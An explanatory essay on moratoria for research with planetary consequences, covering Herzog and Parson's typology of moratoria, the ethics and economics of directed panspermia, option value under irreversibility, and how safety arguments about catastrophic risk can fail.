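# Moratoria on research with planetary consequences: from directed panspermia to transformative AI

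## What is a moratorium on research, and when is a risk planetary?

Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, called for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending microbes to other worlds to start life there. They feared that sentient creatures might evolve on those worlds and suffer on an astronomical scale, and they wanted the moratorium to last at least until someone can predict the outcome of such a project.

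For decades, scientists, ethicists and campaigners have called for moratoria on activities ranging from splicing DNA and making viruses more dangerous to cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight and colliding heavy nuclei in particle accelerators. They have also called for moratoria on creating mirror bacteria (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses), sending messages to extraterrestrials, and developing transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In each case, somebody believes the activity carries a small or unknown chance of harm far beyond the people who engage in it.

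### The parts of a moratorium

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor could give a debtor more time to pay by edict. Lawyers later applied it to the suspension of almost anything. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. It must be provisional, even if nobody has specified when it ends. When it does end, the activity may resume, with or without controls, or be banned permanently.

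Whoever sets up a moratorium has to define its scope, its actors and its termination conditions. The scope is the activities that the moratorium suspends, and it can be hard to define. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the intentional modification of the global climate to counter warming. All cover large-scale deployment. The strictest also suspend the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few are vague enough to include computer modelling, so an enforcer would have to judge research by its purpose. Scope can vary even within one proposal. Soryl and Sandberg's abstract concerns directed panspermia itself, while a passage from their paper quoted on the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams would suspend the development of the technologies for it.

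A moratorium involves the people who adopt it and the people it binds. These may be the same people, as when researchers agree among themselves to stop, and then they can usually enforce it only by persuasion. A government or funding agency that restrains others can use law or funding to enforce it.

Termination conditions determine when the moratorium ends. They can be a fixed period (ten years), an outside event (warming beyond 2.5 degrees), a decision rule (a majority vote at an annual meeting), or a combination of these. Some of the climate engineering proposals would end the suspension once the public has more confidence in the research. Others would end it only once countries have adequately limited their greenhouse gas emissions, which is unrelated to the safety of the technology. In a voluntary moratorium, such conditions are shared expectations that the people in charge at the time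 may or may not honour.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no built-in end. In practice, the difference can be small. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation opposed to climate engineering, has demanded both almost at once, and the moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea eventually became a full ban.

A funding pause stops research only indirectly, by withholding money. It can be used to impose a moratorium, as when US federal agencies suspended funding for some research on enhanced viruses, but it doesn't cover laboratories that fund their own work. A licence system allows an activity case by case, subject to conditions, and can become a moratorium if the authority stops issuing licences. In 1999, twelve European Union member states, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified organisms. The first approval under revised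 rules came in April 2004, though the EU's official position is that there was never a moratorium.

A voluntary promise may well be a moratorium, since the definition does not require legal force. However, the promise binds only those who made it.

### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose, and the sorting matters because a design that suits one purpose can defeat another.

A risk-management moratorium responds to an activity that may do serious harm which nobody yet understands well. Existing controls look inadequate, and continuing the activity makes matters worse, usually because the field is growing fast. A single laboratory that stops achieves little, so the suspension has to be collective. Supporters often include people who do the work, some because they share the worry and others because they expect a pause of their own design to head off stricter rules from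 outside. Meanwhile, researchers have to assess the risk and somebody has to develop controls, so the moratorium must allow the necessary safety research to continue. It succeeds if people inside and outside the field regard the eventual decision as prudent and legitimate. Herzog and Parson judge the suspension of recombinant DNA research (work that joins genetic material from different organisms) highly effective by this standard. They rate a pause led by virus researchers much lower, because outsiders found the accompanying controls too permissive and grew more alarmed.

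A principled-conflict moratorium comes out of a dispute in which some opponents think the activity is wrong in itself, so no safety finding could change their minds. They would prefer a ban but lack the support to get it, so they settle for a moratorium. Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders never back such a moratorium and that a government or other outside authority always imposes it. While it lasts, opponents try to make it permanent and supporters of the activity try to end it, so the two sides share no measure of success. The delay can still benefit both sides. During the dispute over fetal research, scientists found sources of stem cells other than embryos, which made part of the work less controversial.

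Parties to a bargaining moratorium know roughly what they want and expect a deal to benefit them all. They suspend acts that each finds tempting but would wreck the talks, such as seizing a resource they are negotiating how to divide. Only the bargaining parties take part, and in all of Herzog and Parson's cases these were states. The terms must be fair enough for everyone to comply and must last long enough for the negotiators to finish. The moratorium succeeds if the parties reach an agreement, though sometimes the suspension itself becomes the settlement. For example, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 ruled out new territorial claims but left existing ones in place, and the dispute over those faded without being resolved.

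This scheme rests on twelve historical cases, seven from diplomacy and five from contested science and technology. That is a small sample, but Herzog and Parson found that most earlier scholars had described a single case and no study drew on more than two. They left out moratoria that were proposed but never put into effect, so their cases can show how a moratorium works once it exists, but not how often a call for one succeeds.

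Only seven of the twelve fit a single type. The other five (sea dumping of radioactive waste, whaling, human cloning, genetically modified crops and Antarctic mining) have mixed motives, which limits how far evidence can settle disputes about them. The scientific committee on whaling repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction. If the moratorium had been purely about managing risk, that would have been a reason to relax the rules. But opponents who thought it wrong to kill whales attacked the committee's methods, and the conflict continued.

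Another worry about climate engineering is that future governments will use it badly, perhaps by relying on it instead of cutting emissions or by deploying it in a panic. Herzog and Parson call this socio-political risk, and it fits none of the three types well. Testing the technology cannot settle the worry, because it concerns decisions that politicians have not yet made. Herzog and Parson find the strongest versions of it too vague to be persuasive, but they think it is serious enough to justify somewhat broadening a moratorium's scope and tightening the conditions for ending it.

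### When a risk is planetary

A risk is planetary if the harm could reach the whole Earth, or whole other worlds, whoever caused it. Most laboratory dangers have a smaller reach. An explosion may kill everyone in the building and go no further, whereas an escaped microbe can multiply and travel. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* deals with the extreme case, the suggestion that a new physics experiment might end life on Earth. Mining in Antarctica is not a planetary risk by this definition, however much damage it might do there.

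Planetary harms also tend to be irreversible. Critics of precaution reply that innovation proceeds by trial and error and that people are safer today because earlier generations took risks. This is true of bridges and boilers, but trial and error works only if somebody survives the error and can correct it. But irreversibility does not always favour a halt. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes, greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so failing to act can be as hard to undo as acting.

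The remaining feature is that the harm would fall on people who had no say. Ordinary risk management adds up harms and benefits regardless of who they fall on. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this ignores whether a person took a risk willingly, as a mountaineer does, or had it imposed on them. Almost everyone exposed to a planetary risk is a bystander, including people in countries that do no such research and people not yet born, and no procedure for seeking consent could include them all. Some philosophers therefore defend precaution as an extension of the harm principle, the view that a state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. The principle usually requires the harm to be probable, but the extended version drops this requirement where the harm is severe enough and scientifically plausible.

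### Small probabilities and unknown ones

Decision theorists use "risk" only when one knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. They call it "uncertainty" when one knows the outcomes but has no probabilities, or only imprecise ones, and "ignorance" when one doesn't know all the possible outcomes. "Planetary risk" uses the word in its everyday sense, which covers all three.

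The impact of a large asteroid comes close to a risk in the strict sense. Such impacts have happened before, and experts put the annual probability at about one in a billion. The fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator, was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that, if stable, might grow until they destroyed the Earth. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz argued from astrophysical evidence that the annual probability of this was below 1 in 5 million. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) interprets the figure as an upper limit on the chance that the laws of nature allow stable strangelets, that the collider would make at least one, and that it would then grow unchecked. The figure is therefore a measure of uncertainty about physics rather than a frequency calculated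 from past disasters.

Even a careful calculation leaves something out. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the soundness of the argument and ¬A for a flaw in it. Then

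P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure of roughly one in a billion.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, though the rate in physics may be lower. They concede that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is generally even harder to estimate, and they chose one in a thousand for it as an illustration. The product of the two, one in a million, is therefore not a corrected estimate of the risk. But the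 example does show that a very small published probability cannot serve as an upper limit. A hidden flaw could in principle mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims, but a figure already close to zero can hardly go lower. A second, independent argument for safety does help, because both arguments would have to fail.

Scientists' working habits do not prepare them to rule out a global catastrophe. In everyday research, they often drop a hypothesis that has a 1 per cent chance of being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* contrasts this with ruling out a catastrophe, where even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high.

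Justifying a moratorium takes more than imagining how research could go wrong. The OECD, summarising the work of a UNESCO commission, reserves precaution for cases where scientific findings about the harm exist but are inconclusive. The ethicist David Resnik likewise counts a threat as plausible only if there are scientific grounds for it, such as precedent, analogy or coherence with what is already known.

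A risk-management moratorium has a clear purpose when the probability of disaster is unknown and research could narrow it down. If the probability is already known to be small, people would learn little more about the danger by waiting, and the decision depends on whether the benefits are worth the risk. Better measurement alone will not determine how unlikely a disaster must be before an experiment may go ahead.

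### Calls for a halt and their results

The rows below on viruses, geoengineering, nuclear tests and Antarctica describe the situation as of April 2016, when Herzog and Parson wrote. Richard Posner, named in the collider row, is an American judge who discussed RHIC in a 2004 book on catastrophes.

| Activity | Feared harm | Who asked for a halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research | Escape of altered organisms from laboratories | Researchers in the field | Moratorium, then enforceable safety guidelines |
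| Research on enhanced viruses | Escape of a more dangerous virus | Researchers, then US funding agencies | Researchers' pause, then a broader funding moratorium, still unresolved |
| Solar geoengineering | Severe disruption of global and regional climate | Scientists, campaign groups, former officials | Non-binding resolutions only |
| Particle colliders | Strangelets that destroy the Earth | Posner, who proposed a review board with power to forbid experiments | No moratorium |
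| Directed panspermia | Astronomical suffering on other worlds | Soryl and Sandberg | Proposal only |
| Nuclear weapons tests | Radioactive fallout, an arms race | Anti-nuclear movements | National moratoria; a 1996 test-ban treaty, not in force |
| Antarctic mining | Damage to the continent's environment | Environmental organisations | Fifty-year moratorium under a 1991 protocol |

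## Why have ethicists asked for a moratorium on sending life to other planets?

Directed panspermia began as a theory about how life on Earth started. In 1973 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and Leslie Orgel suggested that an alien civilisation might have sent microbes here. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) gives scientific curiosity and the prospect of extinction as possible motives. According to Makukov and shCherbak (2014), in *Space ethics to test directed panspermia*, Crick and Orgel made the theory plausible by arguing that if humans could one day seed a lifeless planet, another civilisation could have seeded Earth.

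This led people to ask whether humans should send life to other planets. Carl Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii had raised the possibility in 1966, and in 1979 Michael Mautner and Gregory Matloff published a technical and ethical evaluation of seeding the universe, which they favoured. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes this as a 180-degree turn in the meaning of "directed panspermia", since humans had become the senders.

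In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, the physicist Gros (2016) proposed the Genesis project, a plan to send microbes to planets that are habitable only temporarily. Some planets stay habitable for only a few hundred million to about two billion years, perhaps because their star brightens or their orbit becomes unstable. Complex life took longer than that to appear on Earth, so it would not have time to evolve on such a planet. Gros wants to give it a head start of about three billion years. A robotic probe would inspect the planet from orbit, make suitable microbes in an on-board gene laboratory and drop them in tiny capsules. The microbes would include bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes, which have the same complex type of cell as animals and plants. Gros expects ecological disasters at first, such as runaway algal blooms, and a stable ecosystem within a few thousand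 years. Animals might evolve much later without further help. He says explicitly that the project is not for human benefit.

### Why it may be cheap

A scientific probe has to return data within about a human lifetime or nobody will pay for it, so it must travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A seeding mission can travel more slowly, which takes much less energy, because a few thousand extra years make no difference to evolution. It also needs no crew and no attention after launch.

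According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg think a 1 kg container would be a large enough payload. It would hold freeze-dried bacterial spores in sheaths that block ultraviolet light and dissolve in water, and it could open by thermal expansion near a star, without electronics. When dried and frozen, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a dose of 140 kilograys, equal to hundreds of millions of years of background radiation on Earth. Unshielded spores would not last nearly as long in interstellar space, which is much harsher than the Earth's surface.

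One kilogram is very light for a spacecraft, and other estimates are far higher. Gros (2019) later estimated in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* that a Genesis probe would weigh several tons. Most of the difference comes from braking. His probe would cruise at 1,000 km/s and slow down with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop with a radius of 50 km that pushes against the protons between the stars. The loop alone would weigh about 1.5 tons.

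A 1 kg capsule without brakes must travel slowly if the life it carries is to survive arrival. Kakharov and Loeb (2026) calculate in *Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS* that a capsule hitting a comet at 60 km/s would release 1.8 billion joules per kilogram, more than 400 times the energy of the same mass of TNT, and nothing alive would survive. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 1,000 km/s would release almost 280 times as much. At the speed of the Voyager probes, covering one light year takes about 19,000 years and reaching the nearest star takes some 80,000.

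Comets could both carry microbes and shield them from radiation. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) describes a proposal by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden to inject microbes into comets that are leaving the solar system. A metre of ice reduces the radiation dose by a factor of about 100,000. As the comet passed other stars, it would shed dust grains large enough to carry microbes and small enough to enter an atmosphere without much heating. This is one of the cheapest methods, but it gives the sender very little control over where the microbes go, because a comet's long-term path is almost impossible to predict. The comet would also take 100,000 to a million years just to pass near another star.

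In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that even small nations and wealthy individuals will very soon be able to afford to seed other planets with life. That may be optimistic, as nobody has yet sent a craft to another star, let alone stopped one there. But his expectation explains why he and Soryl worry about coordination as well as ethics.

### The case for seeding

The philosopher Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, sets out what he calls the favourable case. It has four premises:

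1. Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer in other solar systems.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Existential risks threaten humanity, and with it the chance to send life anywhere.

Sivula concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life to other solar systems, meaning a duty that holds unless something outweighs it.

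The first premise is fairly well supported. The Sun is getting hotter and will eventually sterilise the Earth, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions of years.

For the second, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that every other living thing will die painlessly after her, and that she could save some of them with a fair amount of effort. She doesn't. Sivula thinks most of us would say she did wrong, even though no human is left for her to harm. This is some evidence that people value life apart from its use to humans, but it doesn't show that they value bacteria. Readers may well be picturing forests and birds, and a welfarist can regret the loss of happy birds.

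The third premise is easier to satisfy than it looks. Nobody knows how easily life starts, but Sivula's argument requires only a non-trivial chance that life is rare, because the gain would be billions of years of life that would not otherwise exist. The fourth premise explains why humanity shouldn't wait a few hundred million years.

He also argues from moral uncertainty. More life might always be better, or better with diminishing returns, or neither better nor worse. Seeding is good on the first two views and only wastes money on the third, so someone who can't decide between them should lean towards seeding. The argument works only if no reasonable view counts additional life as bad.

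The strength of the case for a moratorium depends on which theory of value is correct and how common life is. Sivula compares anthropocentrism, the view that only humans have value in themselves, with two forms of biocentrism. Under the strong form, all living things have such value, while under the weak form only some do, such as complex or sentient ones. The table shows his assessment before he considers objections.

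| Theory of value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case |
| Weak biocentrism | Strong case | Strong case, if the seeds can evolve into the valued kind of life | Weak case |
| Strong biocentrism | Very strong case | Good case if diversity matters | Unclear |

An anthropocentrist might still support seeding other planets so that humans feel less alone in the universe, though she would probably rather spend the money on keeping humans alive. People who think that life descended from life on Earth has special value could favour seeding even if the galaxy already had plenty of life.

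### Harm to native life

Seeding is meant to promote life, but it could destroy life that a planet already has. Microbes from Earth might infect native organisms or compete with them, much as European rabbits and red foxes damaged the ecology of Australia. McKay, Davies and Worden point out that nobody can prove a planet is lifeless. Its organisms may be scarce or produce signs that astronomers don't recognise. A comet that seeds a barren planet could later contaminate an inhabited one.

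Most of the proposed remedies are to choose targets where life is unlikely to have started. Makukov and shCherbak suggest clouds of gas that are still forming stars, which would also spare the sender from having to aim at a single planet. Gros suggests planets of M dwarfs, the most common type of star. Young M dwarfs stay unusually bright for up to several hundred million years, long enough for their radiation to split a planet's water into hydrogen, which escapes, and oxygen, which mostly stays. Early oxygen might prevent life from starting, because it disrupts the necessary chemistry, but microbes that arrived later could thrive. If this is right, the galaxy may contain many habitable planets where life can never begin. Gros presents this as a conjecture that needs much more research.

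His probe would also check for higher life from orbit and abort if it detected any. It would have to do this autonomously, because instructions from Earth would depend on people honouring a contract across many generations. Bacteria are a harder case. Gros admits that replacing native microbes would flagrantly violate the current consensus on planetary protection, but he notes that nobody worries about killing bacteria when brushing their teeth, and he leans towards allowing it where the introduced microbes could evolve into something complex. Many weak biocentrists can accept that reasoning, but strong biocentrists can't.

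Sivula thinks that better technology could reduce this danger enough to make seeding permissible. He is less hopeful about the next objection.

### The spread of suffering

Microbes sent to another planet may evolve into animals that can suffer. On Earth, most animals have many offspring, and nearly all of them die before adulthood. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season, and a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000. Many of the young die before they can feel anything, but most of those that become sentient starve or get eaten. If short, painful lives are typical of sentient animals, nature may contain more suffering than happiness, and a seeded planet could repeat that imbalance for billions of years.

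The philosopher Gary O'Brien made the fullest case against seeding on these grounds in 2022. He argues that structural features of natural selection explain the suffering of wild animals, so it is not an accident of Earth's history. Since natural selection would also operate on the target planet, we can predict that suffering would prevail there too.

O'Brien's second argument comes from procreative ethics, the study of what people owe to those they bring into existence. Creators have duties to their sentient creations, as parents have a duty to feed and protect a child. People who send microbes to another star cannot fulfil these duties, because they would be long dead before the first animal evolved. Since this argument does not depend on adding up pleasure and pain, it would count against seeding even if the animals' lives turned out slightly better than not existing.

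The first argument is disputed, because biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether suffering dominates nature. This is partly because nobody knows when a larva becomes sentient or how to compare its death with an adult's life. Earth is also the only example we have, and consciousness here might be an anomaly. The reviewer at Centauri Dreams objects that all life involves suffering, yet we choose it over the alternative. But we make that choice for ourselves, while someone who starts a biosphere makes it for trillions of others, most of whom will have worse lives than the reviewer's.

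Sivula concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding other planets until further research settles some of the empirical questions. His dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025), also considers whether seeding is unnatural and whether lifeless landscapes have value of their own. He gives both concerns less weight than native life and suffering, and still thinks the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad.

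### From caution to a moratorium

Soryl and Sandberg reach a similar conclusion and propose a moratorium. They start from a conflict between two moral theories. Biocentrism supports seeding other planets because it would make life more abundant and protect it from extinction on Earth. Welfarism supports seeding only if the resulting creatures would have good lives, and otherwise counts it as an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. We don't know which theory is right or what would evolve. A launch might be impossible to undo, but waiting keeps both options open as long as we can still launch later.

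The argument so far gives each potential sender a reason to be careful. Soryl and Sandberg want a collective moratorium because of their last premise, that space technology lacks global coordination. If dozens of governments and rich individuals could launch, and all but one decided to wait, that one would still send life to other planets. People who send messages to extraterrestrials create the same problem. Sandberg writes that he leans towards one of the two theories and Soryl towards the other, so their shared conclusion doesn't require agreement about what makes life valuable.

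They describe two possible scopes for the moratorium, seeding itself and developing the technology for it, which differ greatly in practice. Suspending launches would leave scientists free to study hardy microbes and to design and test probes. Suspending development could cover much ordinary science, because Gros would launch his probe with the same type of laser array that others want for scientific flybys, and people have other reasons to improve gene synthesis. An enforcer would have to decide which projects were intended for seeding. The narrower scope is easier to defend, as long as somebody can stop a launch.

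The condition for ending the moratorium also varies. In the abstract, the moratorium can't end until we can predict the outcome of seeding. The passage quoted on Centauri Dreams instead requires a clear strategy for seeding without risking astronomical suffering. Soryl and Sandberg also want the moratorium to be used for debate, so that seeding can't happen without widespread agreement among people who care about the long-term future of space.

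### What waiting costs

Sandberg warns that we can't wait too long, because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies away. He and Soryl estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies and their roughly one billion potentially habitable planets permanently out of reach.

A billion planets sounds like an emergency until one divides by the total. Rational Animations, in a video script that draws on a paper by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, puts the number of reachable galaxies at up to four billion. At three galaxies a year, a century of delay costs 300 of them:

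300 / 4,000,000,000 = 0.000000075

That is about one galaxy in 13 million. At a constant rate, losing one per cent would take around 13 million years.

The total is uncertain, but a different method gives a similar answer. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If a typical galaxy has 200 billion stars, as ours may, those stars make up ten billion galaxies, and the century's loss falls to about one in 33 million.

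Even this overstates what the cheap missions would lose by waiting. The galaxies that move out of reach each year are at the edge of what light could reach, so only a craft travelling at almost the speed of light could have got to them. A Genesis probe at 1,000 km/s would need about 750 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Gravity holds the Milky Way together, so the expansion of the universe won't carry its planets out of reach if a project to seed them is delayed.

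Biocentrists and welfarists would nevertheless read the number differently. To a biocentrist, 100 billion planets lost in a century are 100 billion worlds that might have had life, and the fact that many more remain doesn't make that loss unreal. She should still wait if waiting makes success more likely. Suppose that value is proportional to the number of planets seeded, and that seeding has a probability of success p₀ now and p₁ in a century. Considering only the loss of galaxies, she does better to wait when

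p₁ × (1 − 0.000000075) > p₀.

An improvement of one part in 13 million is enough. A century of research on exoplanets and microbes would surely achieve that.

A welfarist can't tell whether losing these planets is bad until she knows what the creatures' lives would be like. If their lives would be good on balance, she regrets the loss much as the biocentrist does. If they would be bad, every planet that becomes unreachable is one that nobody can turn into what Sandberg calls a "suffering machine". A larger number of lost planets wouldn't help her decide, because it would increase the potential good and the potential suffering equally.

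### Does danger on Earth favour haste?

Mautner and Matloff had a more pressing reason to hurry. They argued that a civilisation gains the ability to spread life and the ability to destroy itself at the same time. Sivula adds that a catastrophe that killed every human might leave plenty of other life on Earth, but would probably end any chance of sending that life elsewhere. Another species as intelligent as ours might never evolve, and if one did, it might not develop interstellar travel or want to seed other planets.

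Expert estimates of the danger are high, though very uncertain. Sivula cites Toby Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century and Nick Bostrom's view that it would be wrong to put the total risk below 25 per cent. Using Ord's figure, and supposing that any such catastrophe would prevent seeding, the biocentrist should wait a century only if

p₁ × 5/6 > p₀,

which means that waiting must make success at least a fifth more likely. This is a much higher bar than the one set by the expanding universe. It is still a low one today, when nobody can deliver a payload to another star or name a planet that is habitable and lifeless. Once the technology works and improves only slowly, the same calculation would favour launching.

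The argument has little force for anyone but biocentrists. Anthropocentrists gain nothing if microbes outlive humanity, and would rather spend the money on preventing the catastrophe. Biocentrists should also prefer prevention, up to a point, because a civilisation that survives can seed other planets later. Welfarists who expect life on seeded planets to be miserable have no reason to hurry.

As a compromise, the philosopher Tony Milligan would allow seeding once we know that the bacteria pose no significant threat, and would loosen that requirement if the danger to humanity grew. This would need a moratorium that suspends launches but permits development, because loosening the rules in a crisis would achieve nothing if nobody had built the probes. Even with probes ready, some catastrophes would come too suddenly for us to launch in time.

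### Could the moratorium ever end?

Taken literally, the condition in Soryl and Sandberg's abstract may be impossible to meet. Evolution on Earth took about a billion years to produce modern bacteria and another billion to produce eukaryotic cells. No one can run an experiment that long before deciding whether to send life to another planet, and the results of actually sending it would come far too late to inform the decision.

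Sivula's conditions are more modest. He would support seeding if we were sufficiently confident that life is rare in our galaxy, that the mission wouldn't significantly threaten life elsewhere and that suffering would be unlikely to dominate. Astronomers can make progress on the first two by surveying exoplanets, though they may never be sure. For the third, biologists can study whether suffering prevails on Earth, but whether the same would hold on another planet will remain a guess.

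Sending simpler organisms might satisfy the condition about strategy. On Gros's timescales, bacteria alone would be unlikely to evolve into animals on a planet that stays habitable for only a few hundred million years. They would multiply and eventually die out without anything having suffered. A strong biocentrist could count that as a success, but it would defeat the purpose of the Genesis project, which sends eukaryotes so that complex life can follow. It would also give up most of the enormous duration that made Sivula's favourable case attractive. On a planet that stays habitable for longer, sentience is harder to rule out.

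Designing the microbes so that their descendants suffer less looks even harder. Makukov and shCherbak consider how to leave a message for intelligent beings who might evolve from the microbes. They conclude that billions of years of mutations would destroy ordinary text written into DNA, and that only the genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate genes into proteins, is stable enough to carry the message. A genetic safeguard against suffering would face the same mutations, and natural selection would also remove it if pain helped animals to survive.

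Agreeing on whether to send life to other planets may be no easier than predicting the results. Even for Mars, *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars (2026)* reports no consensus on whether humans should extend life beyond Earth, only general agreement that scientists should look for existing life first. For directed panspermia, finding no life would answer the objection about harming existing life but not the welfarist objection. Soryl and Sandberg's proposal has the form of a risk-management moratorium, but part of the dispute is about what has value, which no experiment will settle. Biocentrists could agree to begin the moratorium but want to end it long before welfarists did.

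### Who could enforce it?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" (Likavčan, *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, 2025). Nothing in the wording of this clause, which is in Article IX, limits it to the solar system. But the treaty doesn't specify whether adding life to a barren planet is harmful, so a government that regarded life as a benefit could argue that it isn't. Makukov and shCherbak think that seeding would conflict with the treaty's principles mainly if the target were inhabited.

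The detailed rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. Its planetary protection policy sorts missions into five categories by target and type. A mission to an asteroid of no biological interest needs few precautions, while a Mars lander must carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores under NASA's corresponding standard. The categories refer to bodies in the solar system, so a capsule bound for another star's planets does not clearly fit any of them. COSPAR also cannot enforce its policy, though NASA and the European and Japanese space agencies use it as their baseline.

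Gros argues that these rules shouldn't apply to exoplanets. COSPAR's core purpose was to protect the Earth from anything a spacecraft might bring back, and to keep other worlds clean enough for scientists to study. No one will do fieldwork on a planet that takes thousands of years to reach, so contaminating it would do little harm to science. This argument addresses the original reason for the rules but not welfarist concerns. According to *Applied Astrobiology* (2025), planetary protection is meant to shield other worlds until life-detection missions have taken place. Once scientists had looked and found nothing, the restriction would no longer serve a purpose. But for Soryl and Sandberg, the danger of creating new suffering arises on planets that are habitable and lifeless.

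That leaves national governments, which must authorise and supervise their private space operators under Article VI of the treaty. A licensing authority could refuse any launch meant to seed another world, but only if it knew what was on board. In 2019 the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying dormant tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out. A kilogram of spores would be just as easy to hide in a larger spacecraft. A country that wanted to host such launches could also grant the licence.

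## When is it worth waiting if disaster is unlikely but cannot be undone?

A government that postpones launching a probe to another star can still launch it next year, but it cannot call the probe back after launch. Economists studied this asymmetry in more familiar projects in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about environmental costs generally justifies some restriction of the activity that causes them. Planners who act at once give up option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open until they know more.

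### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible project has a 0.6 probability of being worth +100 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −120. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

A conventional cost-benefit analysis would approve the project. But suppose a few years of research would show for certain whether the project is good or bad. The planners could then go ahead if it is good and cancel it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, less the cost of the delay. They should wait if the delay costs less than 48.

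Research seldom gives certainty. If its verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, a good project gets a favourable report with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Planners who go ahead only after a favourable report can expect

0.6 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 120 = 16.8,

again less the cost of the delay. This beats acting now only if the delay costs less than 4.8.

| Chance that the research is right | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Highest cost of delay worth paying |
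|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| 100% | 60 | 48 |

Below about 56 per cent, the research is worthless because the project would still have a positive expected value after an unfavourable report, so the planners would go ahead either way.

A moratorium is worthwhile only if somebody can learn something while it runs that might change the decision. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) states explicitly that postponing a decision gains nothing without learning. Surveys of exoplanets give some reason to delay directed panspermia, but they can't show whether a microbe's descendants would suffer.

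The same arithmetic favours waiting over a permanent ban. In the example, a ban is worth zero, while waiting is worth 16.8 before costs even with the poor research. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. As long as clearing might turn out to be the better choice, waiting is better than committing to preserve the forest for ever, because a government that waits can still preserve it later.

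Waiting can itself have irreversible effects, as with delays in cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is also not always large. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

The possible loss from a planetary risk is so large that even a tiny probability matters. If an experiment had a one in a million chance of killing 6.5 billion people, research that could reliably detect the danger would save 6,500 lives in expectation. If the chance were one in a trillion, the research would save less than a hundredth of a life. The decision to wait may therefore depend on which estimate of the probability we accept.

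### How safety arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues showed how a reported risk of one in a billion can become one in a million once we allow for a flaw in the report. To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct.

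Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had an adequate theory but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

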